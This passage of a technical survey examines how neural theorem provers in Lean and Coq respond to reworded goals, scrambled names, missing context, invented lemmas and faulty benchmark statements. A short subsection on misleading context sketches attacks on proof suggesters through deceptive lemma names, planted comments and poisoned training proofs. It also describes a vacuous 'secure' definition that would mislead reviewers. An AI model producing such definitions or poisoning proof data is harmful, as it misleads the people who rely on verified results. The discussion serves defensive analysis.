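The drops are much larger when the new problem is related to the old one but does more than reword it. *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) started from 75 inequalities that follow from textbook results, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), and derived two new problems from each.

The first kind of problem duplicates the inequality. If the original is f(x) ≥ g(x) and g is never negative, the new problem is f(x) · f(y) ≥ g(x) · g(y), where y is a second set of variables under the same conditions. If g can be negative, the new problem adds the two copies instead. A person would prove the original once, apply it to x and to y, and combine the results. The other kind of problem substitutes an expression for each variable, such as its square or square root, so the original theorem applies once the reader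 spots the substitution.

Olejniczak and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on these problems. At pass@64 it proved 66.7% of the originals and 37.3% of the transformed versions. Zhao and colleagues tested Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B with 3,200 attempts per problem. It proved 80% of the AM-GM originals, 44% of the duplicated versions and 64% of the substituted ones.

The number of attempts mattered a lot for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general-purpose model in the same study. Without a reasoning phase, it proved 48.2% of the AM-GM originals within 32 attempts but only 3.5% of the duplicated versions. With 3,200 attempts, the figures were 52% and 40%, so for many of these problems duplication had made success rare but not impossible. Goedel-Prover-SFT and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 did not recover in this way and barely got above 5% on the duplicated AM-GM problems, however many attempts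 they had.

These are not fair tests of success invariance, and Olejniczak and colleagues note that the transformed problems are not strictly equivalent to the originals under their definition. A duplicated problem takes more work to prove. If a generator writes two separate sub-proofs, each correct half the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only a quarter of the time. Some drop in success is therefore expected even from a model that finds the right approach.

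Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that the models often fail to recognize that the transformed problem can be solved by applying the original inequality twice. Performance on the transformed problem stayed poor even when the prompt included a formal proof of the original. They also found that most models relied heavily on `nlinarith`, a Lean tactic that looks for a proof by multiplying known inequalities together. This may be why duplication lowers performance so much. Three known inequalities give 6 pairwise products (counting squares), while six give 21, so a brute-force approach that barely works for the original can easily fail on the duplicated version. OpenAI's o3, which worked in ordinary mathematical language, solved such problems easily.

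Experiments with informal mathematics show a similar difference between rewording a problem and changing its structure. *EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites one benchmark where equivalent variants lowered average accuracy by 3 to 10%, and another where structural changes lowered it by 10 to 25%. An engineer should expect accuracy to fall moderately when a goal is phrased unusually, and more when it needs a familiar fact in an unfamiliar arrangement.

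### Reformulations written by experts

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these tests and has the least data. It collects 321 problems from undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Domain experts reformulated 30 of them by hand, aiming to make each problem look quite different while keeping the reasoning the same.

In one original problem, the goal is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0,0), (2,0) and (0,1) fill a certain triangle. In the reformulation, the goal is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points. A mathematician will recognise the same problem, because the smallest convex set containing some points consists of exactly their weighted averages. In Lean, however, the prover has to find this fact in the library or prove it, so the reformulation is somewhat harder, at least for a system that doesn't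 know the library well.

Yuan and colleagues counted how often each of 14 systems solved one version of a problem and failed on the other:

| System | Solved only the original | Solved only the reformulation |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Six further systems | 4 each | 2 each |
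| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 SFT, InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 2 each | 2 each |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 Base | 0 | 0 |

Eleven systems did better on the originals and none did better on the reformulations, but this apparently consistent pattern rests on very few problems. If wording made no difference, each disagreement between the two versions would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 4 to 2 would then occur 69% of the time, so it is no evidence that wording matters. Goedel-Prover-V2's 6 to 0 split has a probability of about 3%, but with 14 systems in the table, one such result could easily be luck. The systems' results also aren't independent, because all the systems faced the same 30 problems, 16 of them from probability theory, and several are versions of the same DeepSeek model.

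Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are small but still conclude that current theorem provers depend on how a problem is presented. The counts alone don't establish this, but they are compatible with the much larger samples in miniF2F-rw, which provide most of the evidence.

### Training on rewrites

If models are sensitive to wording because their training data contains each problem in only one form, an obvious remedy is to train them on several forms. Tian and colleagues trained EvolProver, a 7-billion-parameter model built on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, in this way.

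Their program parses a formal statement into a syntax tree, walks through it, and applies rewrite rules at random wherever they fit. There are seven rules:

- changing the order of the hypotheses
- swapping the operands of an operation like addition (commutativity)
- regrouping terms (associativity)
- expanding or factoring products (distributivity)
- De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B"
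- swapping the sides of a symmetric relation such as equality
- replacing a relation by its mirror image, for instance a < b by b > a

All seven preserve the meaning, so the new statements need no further check. Tian and colleagues also had a language model translate theorems into other areas of mathematics and write easier and harder variants. These are new problems, so the team checked that they compiled and had another model judge their content.

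At pass@32, EvolProver proved 52.2% of the original Ineq-Comp problems and 34.0% of the transformed ones, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 64.8% and 34.8%. EvolProver therefore retained 65% of its success rate, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. EvolProver is clearly more robust by this ratio, but only because it proved fewer of the original problems. It also proved slightly fewer of the transformed ones, so a user who wants proofs has no reason to prefer it on these figures. The ratio is still useful for studying how models generalise.

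On another benchmark, FormalMATH-Lite, the full set of extra training data raised the score from 44.7% to 53.9%. That set included new problems as well as rewrites, so the gain can't be credited to the rewrites alone.

Zhao and colleagues had less success with a related approach, fine-tuning a model on synthetic compositions of inequalities. The model improved on compositions of the inequalities it had trained on but not on compositions of new ones. It seems to have learned about particular problems rather than the general trick of splitting a compound inequality into parts.

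### Trying several wordings at once

A user who can't retrain the model can still rephrase the goal. Olejniczak and colleagues call the automated version of this a *rewriting ensemble*. Given a budget of N attempts, it draws K rewrites T₁, …, T_K of the statement and gives each one N/K attempts, rounded down. If any attempt succeeds, the program turns the result into a proof of the original statement by putting the rewriting steps in front, and Lean checks the combined proof. Assuming independent attempts, the chance of success is

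s̄(T) = 1 − E[ (1 − s(T₁))^⌊N/K⌋ · … · (1 − s(T_K))^⌊N/K⌋ ]

where E is the average over the random choice of rewrites. The product is the chance that every attempt on every rewrite fails.

Suppose a goal has two equivalent forms, and each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability s = 0 on the first form and s = 0.2 on the second. With time for eight attempts, making four on each form succeeds with probability 1 − 1⁴ · 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. If the user picks one form at random and spends all eight attempts on it, the chance of success is 0 for the first form and 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83 for the second, or 0.42 on average. Splitting the attempts works better because later attempts on the same form add less. On the second form, the first four attempts give a 0.59 chance of success, and the next four raise it by only 0.24.

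Splitting eight attempts evenly between two equivalent forms also makes failure more informative. An engineer who was 90% sure of the goal should still be 84% sure after eight failures on one randomly chosen form, but only 79% sure after four failures on each form.

Splitting helps when the user's own wording is the bad form, but when it is the good form, splitting lowers the chance of success from 0.83 to 0.59. Olejniczak and colleagues prove that using more rewrites never hurts on average, but their proof assumes that the success rates of all the equivalent forms are independent draws from the same distribution, so that nobody can tell in advance which form is better. This assumption is false on public benchmarks, because the models do better on the original wording.

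They also prove that an ensemble becomes success-invariant as the number of rewrites and the number of attempts on each grow without limit. This has little practical use because, as they point out, plain repeated sampling also solves any problem with s above zero in that limit. Rewriting is therefore useful only if it helps when the number of attempts is limited.

The practical version tries to translate an unfamiliar statement into one that resembles the training data. A program searches Mathlib for lemmas of the form P = Q or "P if and only if Q" that hold without conditions and match some part of the statement. It applies up to two in a row, adds a few standard simplifications, and produces up to 20 variants. GPT-5.4 then turns the proof states back into readable theorem statements, for about $0.009 per problem. The program ranks these variants by how predictable their text is to the prover,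 using the average of −log p over the tokens of the statement, and gives the prover the seven most predictable ones along with the original.

This raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B from 37.3% to 45.5% on the transformed Ineq-Comp problems at pass@64, while its score on the originals fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. The worked example suggests roughly this pattern, with a large gain where the given wording is bad and a small loss where it is good. On the miniF2F test problems, the model gained less than a point at pass@64 (66.8% to 67.6%), and Goedel-Prover-DPO fell from 52.9% to 49.1% at pass@8.

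Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, ensembles can compete with reasoning, which takes nine to ten times as many tokens per attempt. At similar token counts, which method solves more problems depends on the token budget. Eight attempts with rewriting solved 62.6% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 58.0% for one attempt with reasoning. But 64 attempts with rewriting solved 67.6%, compared with 71.0% for eight with reasoning. Rewriting also helped a reasoning model, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, raising its pass@32 on the test problems from 71.3% to 74.4%.

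An engineer can do the same by hand, by restating a goal that the suggester failed to prove and running it again. The final check against the original statement is essential, because a proof of one statement may not work for an equivalent one. For example, Lean can reject a proof of a statement about n + 1 when the original has 1 + n, and the user then needs an extra rewriting step. Without that step, the user has proved a different theorem and only believes that it is equivalent to the original. This would turn a harmless failure under premise 1 into a possible violation of premise 2, which requires that the proved statement is the intended one.

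### Whether stronger systems have the same problem

Most of the models in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. The miniF2F-rw and Ineq-Comp results come mainly from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the systems that now formalise results like Mostow rigidity are far more capable. GPT-5.4 is the strongest general-purpose model in the MathAdv comparison, but its result of 2 against 1 is uninformative. Yuan and colleagues also ran two agents based on GPT-5.4, Codex and OpenGauss, on the main benchmark, but didn't include them in the comparison of original and reformulated problems.

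Agents are likely to be less sensitive to how a goal is stated, because they work with proof states as well as the original text. An agent can rewrite an awkward goal and continue. It can try several wordings, as a rewriting ensemble does, and choose each one based on why the last one failed. Codex proved 21 MathAdv problems that GPT-5.4 had missed when writing whole proofs without tools. Yuan and colleagues found that most successful agent proofs were short, often because the agent had located a suitable library theorem or chosen a simpler formalisation.

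Agents don't always use this freedom, though. Aristotle, for example, left its user's awkward file structure alone for more than 24 hours. A bad wording may also make an agent take more turns to succeed, which a pass rate doesn't measure. A useful test would give the same agent several certified versions of each goal and compare the share it proves, the turns it takes and the money it spends.

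## Dependence on names, context and familiar libraries

Renaming the variables in a theorem makes no difference to the kernel, but it changes the input to a suggester that reads text. Names carry much of the useful information in that input. For example, a programmer can guess that the variables `hd` and `tl` are the head and tail of a list, and that the lemma `posnatMult_comm` is about multiplying positive natural numbers in either order. A suggester that has learned to use names this way may do worse when they are unusual or absent from its training data.

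The certified rewrites of competition problems test only a small part of this. For the renaming rewrites, Olejniczak and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to change only the names of variables and hypotheses, so every library function kept its usual name.

### What names add

Some early neural suggesters for Coq discarded most names. ASTactic received the category of each identifier but nothing to distinguish definitions within a category, because its developers were concerned that uninformative names like `x` would make it perform worse.

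Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues (2022), in *Passport*, put this information back in three ways:

- Their program labels each identifier as a global definition, a local variable or a constructor (a function that builds objects of some type). Identifiers that are common in the training proofs also get a tag of their own, so the model can learn which tactics tend to work when `tl` appears.
- It splits identifiers into pieces, for example `posnatMult` into `pos`, `nat` and `Mult`. Coq's library has a function `Rplus` for adding real numbers and a function `plus` for natural numbers. The theorem that adding the same number to both sides preserves equality has the same short proof for both, and the shared piece `plus` helps the model carry it over.
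- It adds the path of files and modules where each definition lives. "And", "not" and "if and only if" all come from the module `Coq.Init.Logic`, and the tactic `intuition` is good at goals built from them.

The suggesters were trained on 57,719 theorems from CoqGym and tested on 10,782 from other projects, with ten minutes per theorem. The three encodings together raised the number of theorems proved by 29%, 14% and 33% in three existing suggesters.

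The three original suggesters proved 1,259 theorems between them, and adding the three improved versions raised the total to 1,820. This 45% gain is the paper's largest figure, but it overstates the value of names because it compares six suggesters with three. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues found that pooling many training runs can itself raise results by 22%. In a fairer comparison, the three improved suggesters proved 38% more theorems than the three originals.

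The names of global definitions helped most. In a separate test that did not split names into pieces, adding global definitions alone raised the number of proofs by 16%, constructors by 8% and local variables by 0.5%. Adding all three raised it by 33%.

### Replacing names with links

Names could produce these gains in two ways, by identifying which definition appears in the goal and by giving a clue to what it means. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (Blaauwbroek, 2024) describes an encoding of Coq that identifies definitions through links. It stores definitions and proof states as one large graph, where each use of a variable links to the place that introduces it. Local variables and hypotheses then need no names, so renaming them leaves the graph unchanged.

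This holds only for local names. Global definitions keep their names as labels, partly because some would otherwise look identical. For instance, the constructors `true` and `false` have the same graph apart from the label. Hypotheses also carry their position in the list, so reordering them can still change the input. Blaauwbroek calls a more faithful encoding of proof states an open problem.

The links help a model avoid using `rfl` on 0 + n = n in Lean just because it works in Coq. In the graph, "+" links to its definition, where the model can see which argument the definition recurses on. A graph-based suggester also doesn't have to invent names for new hypotheses, so it has fewer choices to get wrong.

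The main drawback is that such a system can't easily use what language models learn from ordinary text. A model trained on mathematics in English has already learned roughly what "+" usually means. Blaauwbroek considers graphs better in theory but thinks text may be easier and more effective in the short term, so his platform provides both.

In *Graph2Tac*, Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024) used the graph to train a neural network that computes a representation of each new definition from its contents and the definitions it refers to. On a sample of 2,000 theorems from Coq packages outside the training set, these representations raised the share of theorems proved from 17.4% to 26.1%. A version that also used the names of definitions did slightly worse. The team wonders whether names made the training task too easy, so that the network learned less from the definitions themselves.

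Global names did help a lot in Passport, probably because its baselines, unlike Graph2Tac, could not identify which definition they were processing. Names may therefore be much less useful once a suggester has access to the definitions behind them.

### Arithmetic with scrambled names

Language models do read names, and Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested what happens when the names become meaningless. The test used the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that builds arithmetic from Peano's axioms, one theorem at a time. Its 68 theorems cover topics such as addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities. For each theorem, the prompt contained the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics. The tactics were basic, such as `rw` and `induction`, without powerful automation, so a model did not need to remember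 anything from Mathlib.

A program scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. At noise level λ, it replaced each character with probability

P = λ^2.5

and also inserted characters with probability 0.4P and deleted them with probability 0.3P. Li used six levels: 0 (the original game), 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The formula makes the first steps small, so the four intermediate levels replace about 2%, 10%, 28% and 57% of characters. Each model tried every theorem five times at each level, which makes 2,040 attempts per model.

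Li used an analysis of variance to test whether the levels' averages differed by more than chance variation between runs would explain. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

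Accuracy fell significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o but not for the other three, which Li classifies as reasoning models. All five took significantly longer to answer. Li concludes that the two general-purpose models had relied on familiar names, while the reasoning models could work from the logical structure.

The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is strong, but the contrast between the two groups is weaker than it looks. With only five runs per level, the test can easily miss a moderate drop, so a non-significant result doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same, and GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 is close to the threshold. The test also treats the six levels as unordered groups, which makes it less sensitive to a steady decline than a trend test would be. GPT-4o's result would no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing five models, which lowers the threshold to 0.01.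 Calling a model robust would require a confidence interval for the drop that rules out large losses.

The hidden structure is also ordinary arithmetic. A model that sees a constant, a function that gives the next element and an operation defined by recursion may recognise the natural numbers whatever their names are. Li points out this limitation and reports that no model mentioned Peano or tried to translate the names back, but a model could use the pattern without mentioning it. Li suggests testing models on entirely new systems of axioms, which would better show whether they can reason in unfamiliar mathematics.

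Li takes the slower responses as a sign that the models had to reconstruct the logical context, but some of the delay could come from processing and generating longer text. Language models process text in short chunks, and random strings usually split into more chunks than English words do. Li measured the time from sending the request to receiving the response, which includes the time needed to handle any extra chunks.

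Partly scrambled names sometimes lowered performance more than random ones. Li suggests that the remaining fragments of familiar names distract the model. If so, misleading names may also lower performance more than meaningless ones.

### Unfamiliar projects

Li's prompts contained everything a proof could need. In a real project, the relevant definitions may be spread over many files, and someone has to decide which to include in the prompt. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, varied this choice on two Rocq projects. The first has 187 theorems about a Rocq translation of Haskell's standard library, made with the tool hs-to-coq. The second, Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems, has 579 theorems.

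Five models each wrote one complete proof per theorem, without seeing error messages. The fullest prompt contained everything earlier in the theorem's file, plus the definitions and lemma statements from other files that the original human proof used (its "dependencies"). Other prompts left out one or both. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved.

| Model | hs-to-coq, full prompt | hs-to-coq, neither | Verdi, full prompt | Verdi, no file | Verdi, no dependencies | Verdi, neither |
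|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5 | 16.6 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 25.7 | 30.6 | 20.2 | 29.4 | 6.6 |
| o4-mini | 51.9 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 21.4 | 30.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 45.5 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 18.7 | 27.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.9 | 25.7 | 25.6 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 6.9 |

Without any context, the models proved fewer than 8% of Verdi's theorems. This is weak evidence about their ability to reason, because the typical prompt was only 167 tokens long and stated a theorem about Verdi's own concepts without defining them. Results on hs-to-coq fell less sharply, possibly because names from Haskell's standard library are familiar enough to guess from, though Bayazıt and colleagues say the reason is unclear. DeepSeek's prover, which was specialised for Lean, did about as well on Rocq as the general models did.

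For Verdi, the file mattered much more than the dependencies. Removing the file lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10.4 percentage points, while removing the dependencies lowered it by 1.2. A file contains earlier proofs as well as statements, so it shows which tactics work on similar goals. The Graph2Tac experiments support this explanation. Tactician's lookup method proved 25.8% of theorems when it could search the 1,000 most recent proof steps, but 15.0% when it could search only the training proofs.

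The human proof of one Verdi theorem used induction and took 29 tactics. OpenAI's o4-mini proved it in four, because the theorem just before it in the file was its contrapositive (the same implication with both sides negated and swapped).

Even the results with a full prompt are somewhat optimistic. The list of dependencies came from a finished human proof, which an engineer with an unproved goal doesn't have. Both projects are also public, and some of the longer proofs generated for Verdi were identical to the originals, so the models may have remembered them from training. The models could do worse on a private project.

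Bayazıt and colleagues logged Rocq's error messages but did not sort them into types. In one odd failure they describe, GPT-4o-mini got the first tactic wrong and then wrote the same `rewrite` over and over. Other models occasionally did similar things. Bayazıt and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lu, Delaware and Zhang, who tried GPT-3.5 on the same 579 Verdi theorems and collected 520 errors. GPT-3.5 often started induction at the right point but then failed to find the right tactics for the resulting goals. These models are now old, and agents should do better at both finding context and fixing details.

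### Lemmas that do not exist

A model that writes proofs as text can also cite a lemma that no library contains. Blaauwbroek and colleagues write in *Graph2Tac* that their text-based comparison model "must 'hallucinate' references to new lemmas", because it cannot look them up. Graph2Tac avoids this by choosing from the lemmas that Coq has loaded, but it therefore cannot write arbitrary expressions.

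*Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) reports that Lean provers with 7 billion parameters consistently tried to use theorems and tactics that don't exist. Larger models can't reliably catch such mistakes just by rereading the code. When Yuan and colleagues gave language models deliberately misleading Lean snippets that compile, the models could often explain what the code meant but wrongly predicted that Lean would reject it.

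A name can also exist in one version of a library and not in another. The hs-to-coq project needs Rocq 8.10, from 2019, because most of its code doesn't work in later versions. Bayazıt and colleagues therefore told the models which version they were writing for, and whether to use the old arithmetic tactic `omega` or its replacement `lia`. Without this information, a model may write a proof that fails in 8.10 but would be correct in a newer version.

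Lean and Rocq report an unknown name immediately, which makes this one of the easiest mistakes to repair. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a Lean prover that does so automatically. It indexes all 176,873 theorems and lemmas in one fixed version of Mathlib. When Lean reports an unknown name, the program splits the name into words and shows the model the three closest matches. In a trial on ten theorems, the model used one of the suggested names in 23 of 32 such cases. The trial is small, and using a real lemma doesn't mean the proof succeeded. Still, invented names mostly waste time, as assumed in premise 1, and a quick lookup can save some of it.

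### Lemmas that a prover stores for later

A prover working on an unfamiliar project could build its own collection of useful lemmas as it goes. LEGO-Prover, a system for Isabelle, was meant to do this. One part uses stored lemmas to turn informal proofs into Isabelle proofs, and another proves and revises new lemmas for the store.

Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, ran LEGO-Prover with five language models on miniF2F and checked which lemmas it used. Across the models, the prompts for successful attempts contained 1,583 stored lemmas. Of these, 346 appeared by name in at least one successful proof, but only 4 in more than one. They found much the same when they searched for slightly modified copies and when they examined the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had published. Many lemmas were too specific. One gives a formula for the product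 of the numbers 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) for all k below n, which is unlikely to be needed in more than one proof.

With four of the five models, LEGO-Prover nevertheless solved more problems than Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a store. It also used at least five times as much computation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore compared the two systems with about the same budget in dollars or tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

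| Model | LEGO-Prover, full cost | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 27.8 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8 | 35.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 8.2 | 15.7 |

When compute is similar, LEGO-Prover has a clear advantage only with Llama. Its apparent gains seem to come mostly from extra attempts. The first three rows use only a tenth or a fifth of the problems, so small differences there mean little.

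The benchmark may explain some of the lack of reuse. Competition problems are largely unrelated, so a lemma for one rarely helps with the next. Stored lemmas might be more useful in Verdi, where theorems build on their neighbours. But LEGO-Prover gives no reason to assume that a suggester will adapt to a project just because it saves its own lemmas.

### Misleading context and poisoned proofs

The unhelpful names and missing definitions described so far were accidents or part of a neutral test. An attacker could also add irrelevant hypotheses, give lemmas deceptive names, write false comments, or plant bad proofs in training data. None of the studies above tried such attacks, and there is very little direct evidence on how well they work against proof suggesters.

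The closest test, *FormalRewardBench* (2026), is a benchmark for reward models, which score proofs rather than suggest them. Some of its prompts ask a language model to alter a correct Lean proof so that it uses the wrong hypothesis, for example by swapping two hypotheses with similar names and types. The benchmark can show whether a reward model detects the error, but not whether similar names would lead a suggester to make it.

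Indirect evidence suggests that context can do harm. Yuan and colleagues found that hints in ordinary language helped general-purpose models but could lower the success of specialised provers. In a study of a verified file system cited by Bayazıt and colleagues, the researchers suspected that models struggle to find the relevant lemmas when a prompt contains too many. At Galois, Claude Code's own mistaken comments led it into further errors, so a comment planted by an attacker could plausibly do the same.

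An attacker could influence a suggester by adding poisoned proofs to its training data. New proofs can affect Tactician's lookup method without any retraining, because it copies tactics from recent proofs in the project. Someone who contributed many valid but unhelpful proofs could make its suggestions worse. Experiments are needed to find out whether this would work on a large language model, and how many bad proofs it would take.

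The damage these attacks can do depends on what the suggester is allowed to write. If a person has fixed the statement and the definitions, a lemma with a deceptive name can make the suggester waste attempts or miss the proof, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks what the lemma states. If the suggester also writes definitions, a deceptive name can mislead the people who review them. Suppose it defines a property `secure` that every program satisfies. The kernel will correctly accept a proof that a program is `secure`, and a reviewer who relies on the name will think the theorem is about security.

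## False, vacuous and misstated goals

A property named `secure` that every program satisfies is an extreme case of a wrong definition. Premise 2, that the statement proved is the one the user intended, also fails in more ordinary ways. For example, someone may write school algebra in a system whose operations differ slightly from those on paper.

### One equation, three theorems

On paper, subtracting b from a and then adding it back gives a. Here is that equation in Lean for natural numbers, once without hypotheses and twice with them:

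```lean
theorem plain   (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
theorem guarded (a b : Nat) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a
theorem vacuous (a b : Nat) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < a) : a - b + b = a
```

`plain` is false. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean, Coq and Isabelle all define 2 − 3 as 0, and for a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. If the kernel is sound, no suggester can prove `plain`. One that tries induction on b will prove the base case, then use the rest of its budget on an induction step that can't be proved, because the equation fails once b exceeds a. The user sees a time-out, just as for a true theorem that is too hard.

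The hypothesis b ≤ a in `guarded` rules out those cases, and the theorem is true. `omega`, a Lean tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, proves it in one step.

`omega` proves `vacuous` just as quickly. It derives a contradiction from h₁ and h₂, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the same proof would work if the conclusion were a − b + b = a + 1. The proof is valid, but the theorem applies only to two numbers that are each smaller than the other. No such numbers exist, so the theorem establishes nothing about subtraction.

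If many of a generator's training problems are vacuous, reinforcement learning can teach it to look for a contradiction before it tries any mathematics.

### Faults in the standard benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such errors in five collections of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. They sort faults by where they enter. Some let a harness accept something that isn't a proof. Others develop as Lean and its library change, or were already in the informal problem. The largest group arises when a person or a model translates the problem into Lean:

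- **A missing hypothesis.** One CombiBench problem takes 997 points in a plane and asks for a proof that the midpoints between them number at least 1,991. The first Lean version allowed the points to coincide. If all 997 are the same point, there is only one midpoint.
- **A missing part of the conclusion.** A 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and for the cases where the two sides are equal. Widely used versions of miniF2F ask only for the inequality.
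- **Contradictory hypotheses.** A CombiBench problem concerns a repeating word with minimal period N. The translation assumed that no number below N is a period, but in Lean 0 is a period of every word, because shifting by 0 changes nothing.
- **The wrong kind of number.** A FormalMATH problem uses natural numbers where the subtraction needs negative ones.

Truncated subtraction reverses the relation between two sets in the FormalMATH problem. Let M contain the numbers a² + 1 and N the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole a and b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N. In the Lean version, truncation makes b² − 4b equal to 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which is a proper subset of M.

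Omitting a conclusion from a formal statement typically makes it easier to prove. Omitting a hypothesis has the opposite effect, because the theorem then has to hold in more cases, and it may become false or stay true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group the two together and say that such omissions typically make a problem easier. Their main example is a linear-algebra exercise in ProofNet that omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. But the theorem holds in every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses, so the formal statement is true and more general than the textbook's. Deciding whether a translation is faulty takes mathematical judgement, and auditors can also get it wrong.

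### 4,833 warnings and 398 certificates

To search at scale, the team wrote programs that inspect each formal statement. When one finds a − b on natural numbers, it tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and issues a warning if it can't. Other checks look for possible division by zero (Lean defines x/0 as 0) and for square roots or logarithms of numbers outside the functions' usual domains. Some checks also produce a certificate, such as concrete values that refute the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other.

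The team ran these programs on 13 released variants of the five collections, 10,318 problems in all if each copy counts separately. They produced 4,833 warnings, of which the team counts 398 as mechanically certified. Some of the variants:

| Variant | Problems | Warnings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, complete | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
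| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 port | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later version of that port | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's corrected version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates, so 4,833 warnings across 10,318 problems do not mean that 47% of the problems are faulty. One statement can trigger several warnings. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same formal statements under different splits, so the same 74 warnings are counted twice. Many warnings are also false alarms, because a condition like b ≤ a can hold for a reason the program fails to find. Between the two versions of the Lean 4 port, warnings rose from 79 to 135 while certified faults fell from 13 to 6.

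The programs also miss errors. For example, they don't flag an inequality that is missing its equality case, because it contains no suspicious arithmetic. So the true error rate could be above or below the rate of warnings.

Even the certified total may include problems that are neither false nor vacuous. More than half of it comes from ProverBench, where the 208 certified findings apparently include the 199 uses of Lean's `axiom` command that the programs found. Declaring an axiom in a problem file is bad practice, but it doesn't by itself show that the problem is false or vacuous. The clearest evidence of faulty problems is the 79 statements, again counting copies separately, for which the programs found a counterexample.

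### Lean users read ProverBench

DeepSeek released the benchmark ProverBench with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. In *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, Rute (2025) wrote that before reading any of the benchmark he feared it would be full of errors, as he thought most recent benchmarks were. He soon found that one algebra problem was false even in English. In this problem, P is a polynomial of degree n that equals 0 at the even numbers and 1 at the odd numbers from 0 to n, and P(n + 1) is supposed to equal 1 when n is even. But when n = 0, P is the constant 0, so P(1) = 0.

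Another user, Niels Voss, looked at three number-theory problems and found mistakes in all three. One requires positive fractions p/q within 1/q² of any real number, which is impossible for −2. Another uses a variable z outside the expression that introduces it. Lean can treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so it accepted this as a claim about every z, and Voss refuted it with small numbers. The same feature left a calculus problem true by accident. It was meant to give the derivative of eˣ at x = e, but Lean treated e as an arbitrary real number, for which the formula also holds. Turning the feature off makes Lean report such names as errors, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend doing so for all benchmarks.

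Alex Meiburg noticed that about a third of the problems used `axiom`. One problem is about a particular linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but its file declares as an axiom that every linear function from pairs of integers to integers satisfies this equation. The function that is always 0 does not, and Eric Wieser derived `False` from the axiom in one line. Thomas Zhu pointed out a more understandable use of axioms. When a problem has parts (a) and (b), the file may state (a) as an axiom for use in (b). Making (a) a hypothesis of (b) would serve the same purpose without the risk of making `False` provable.

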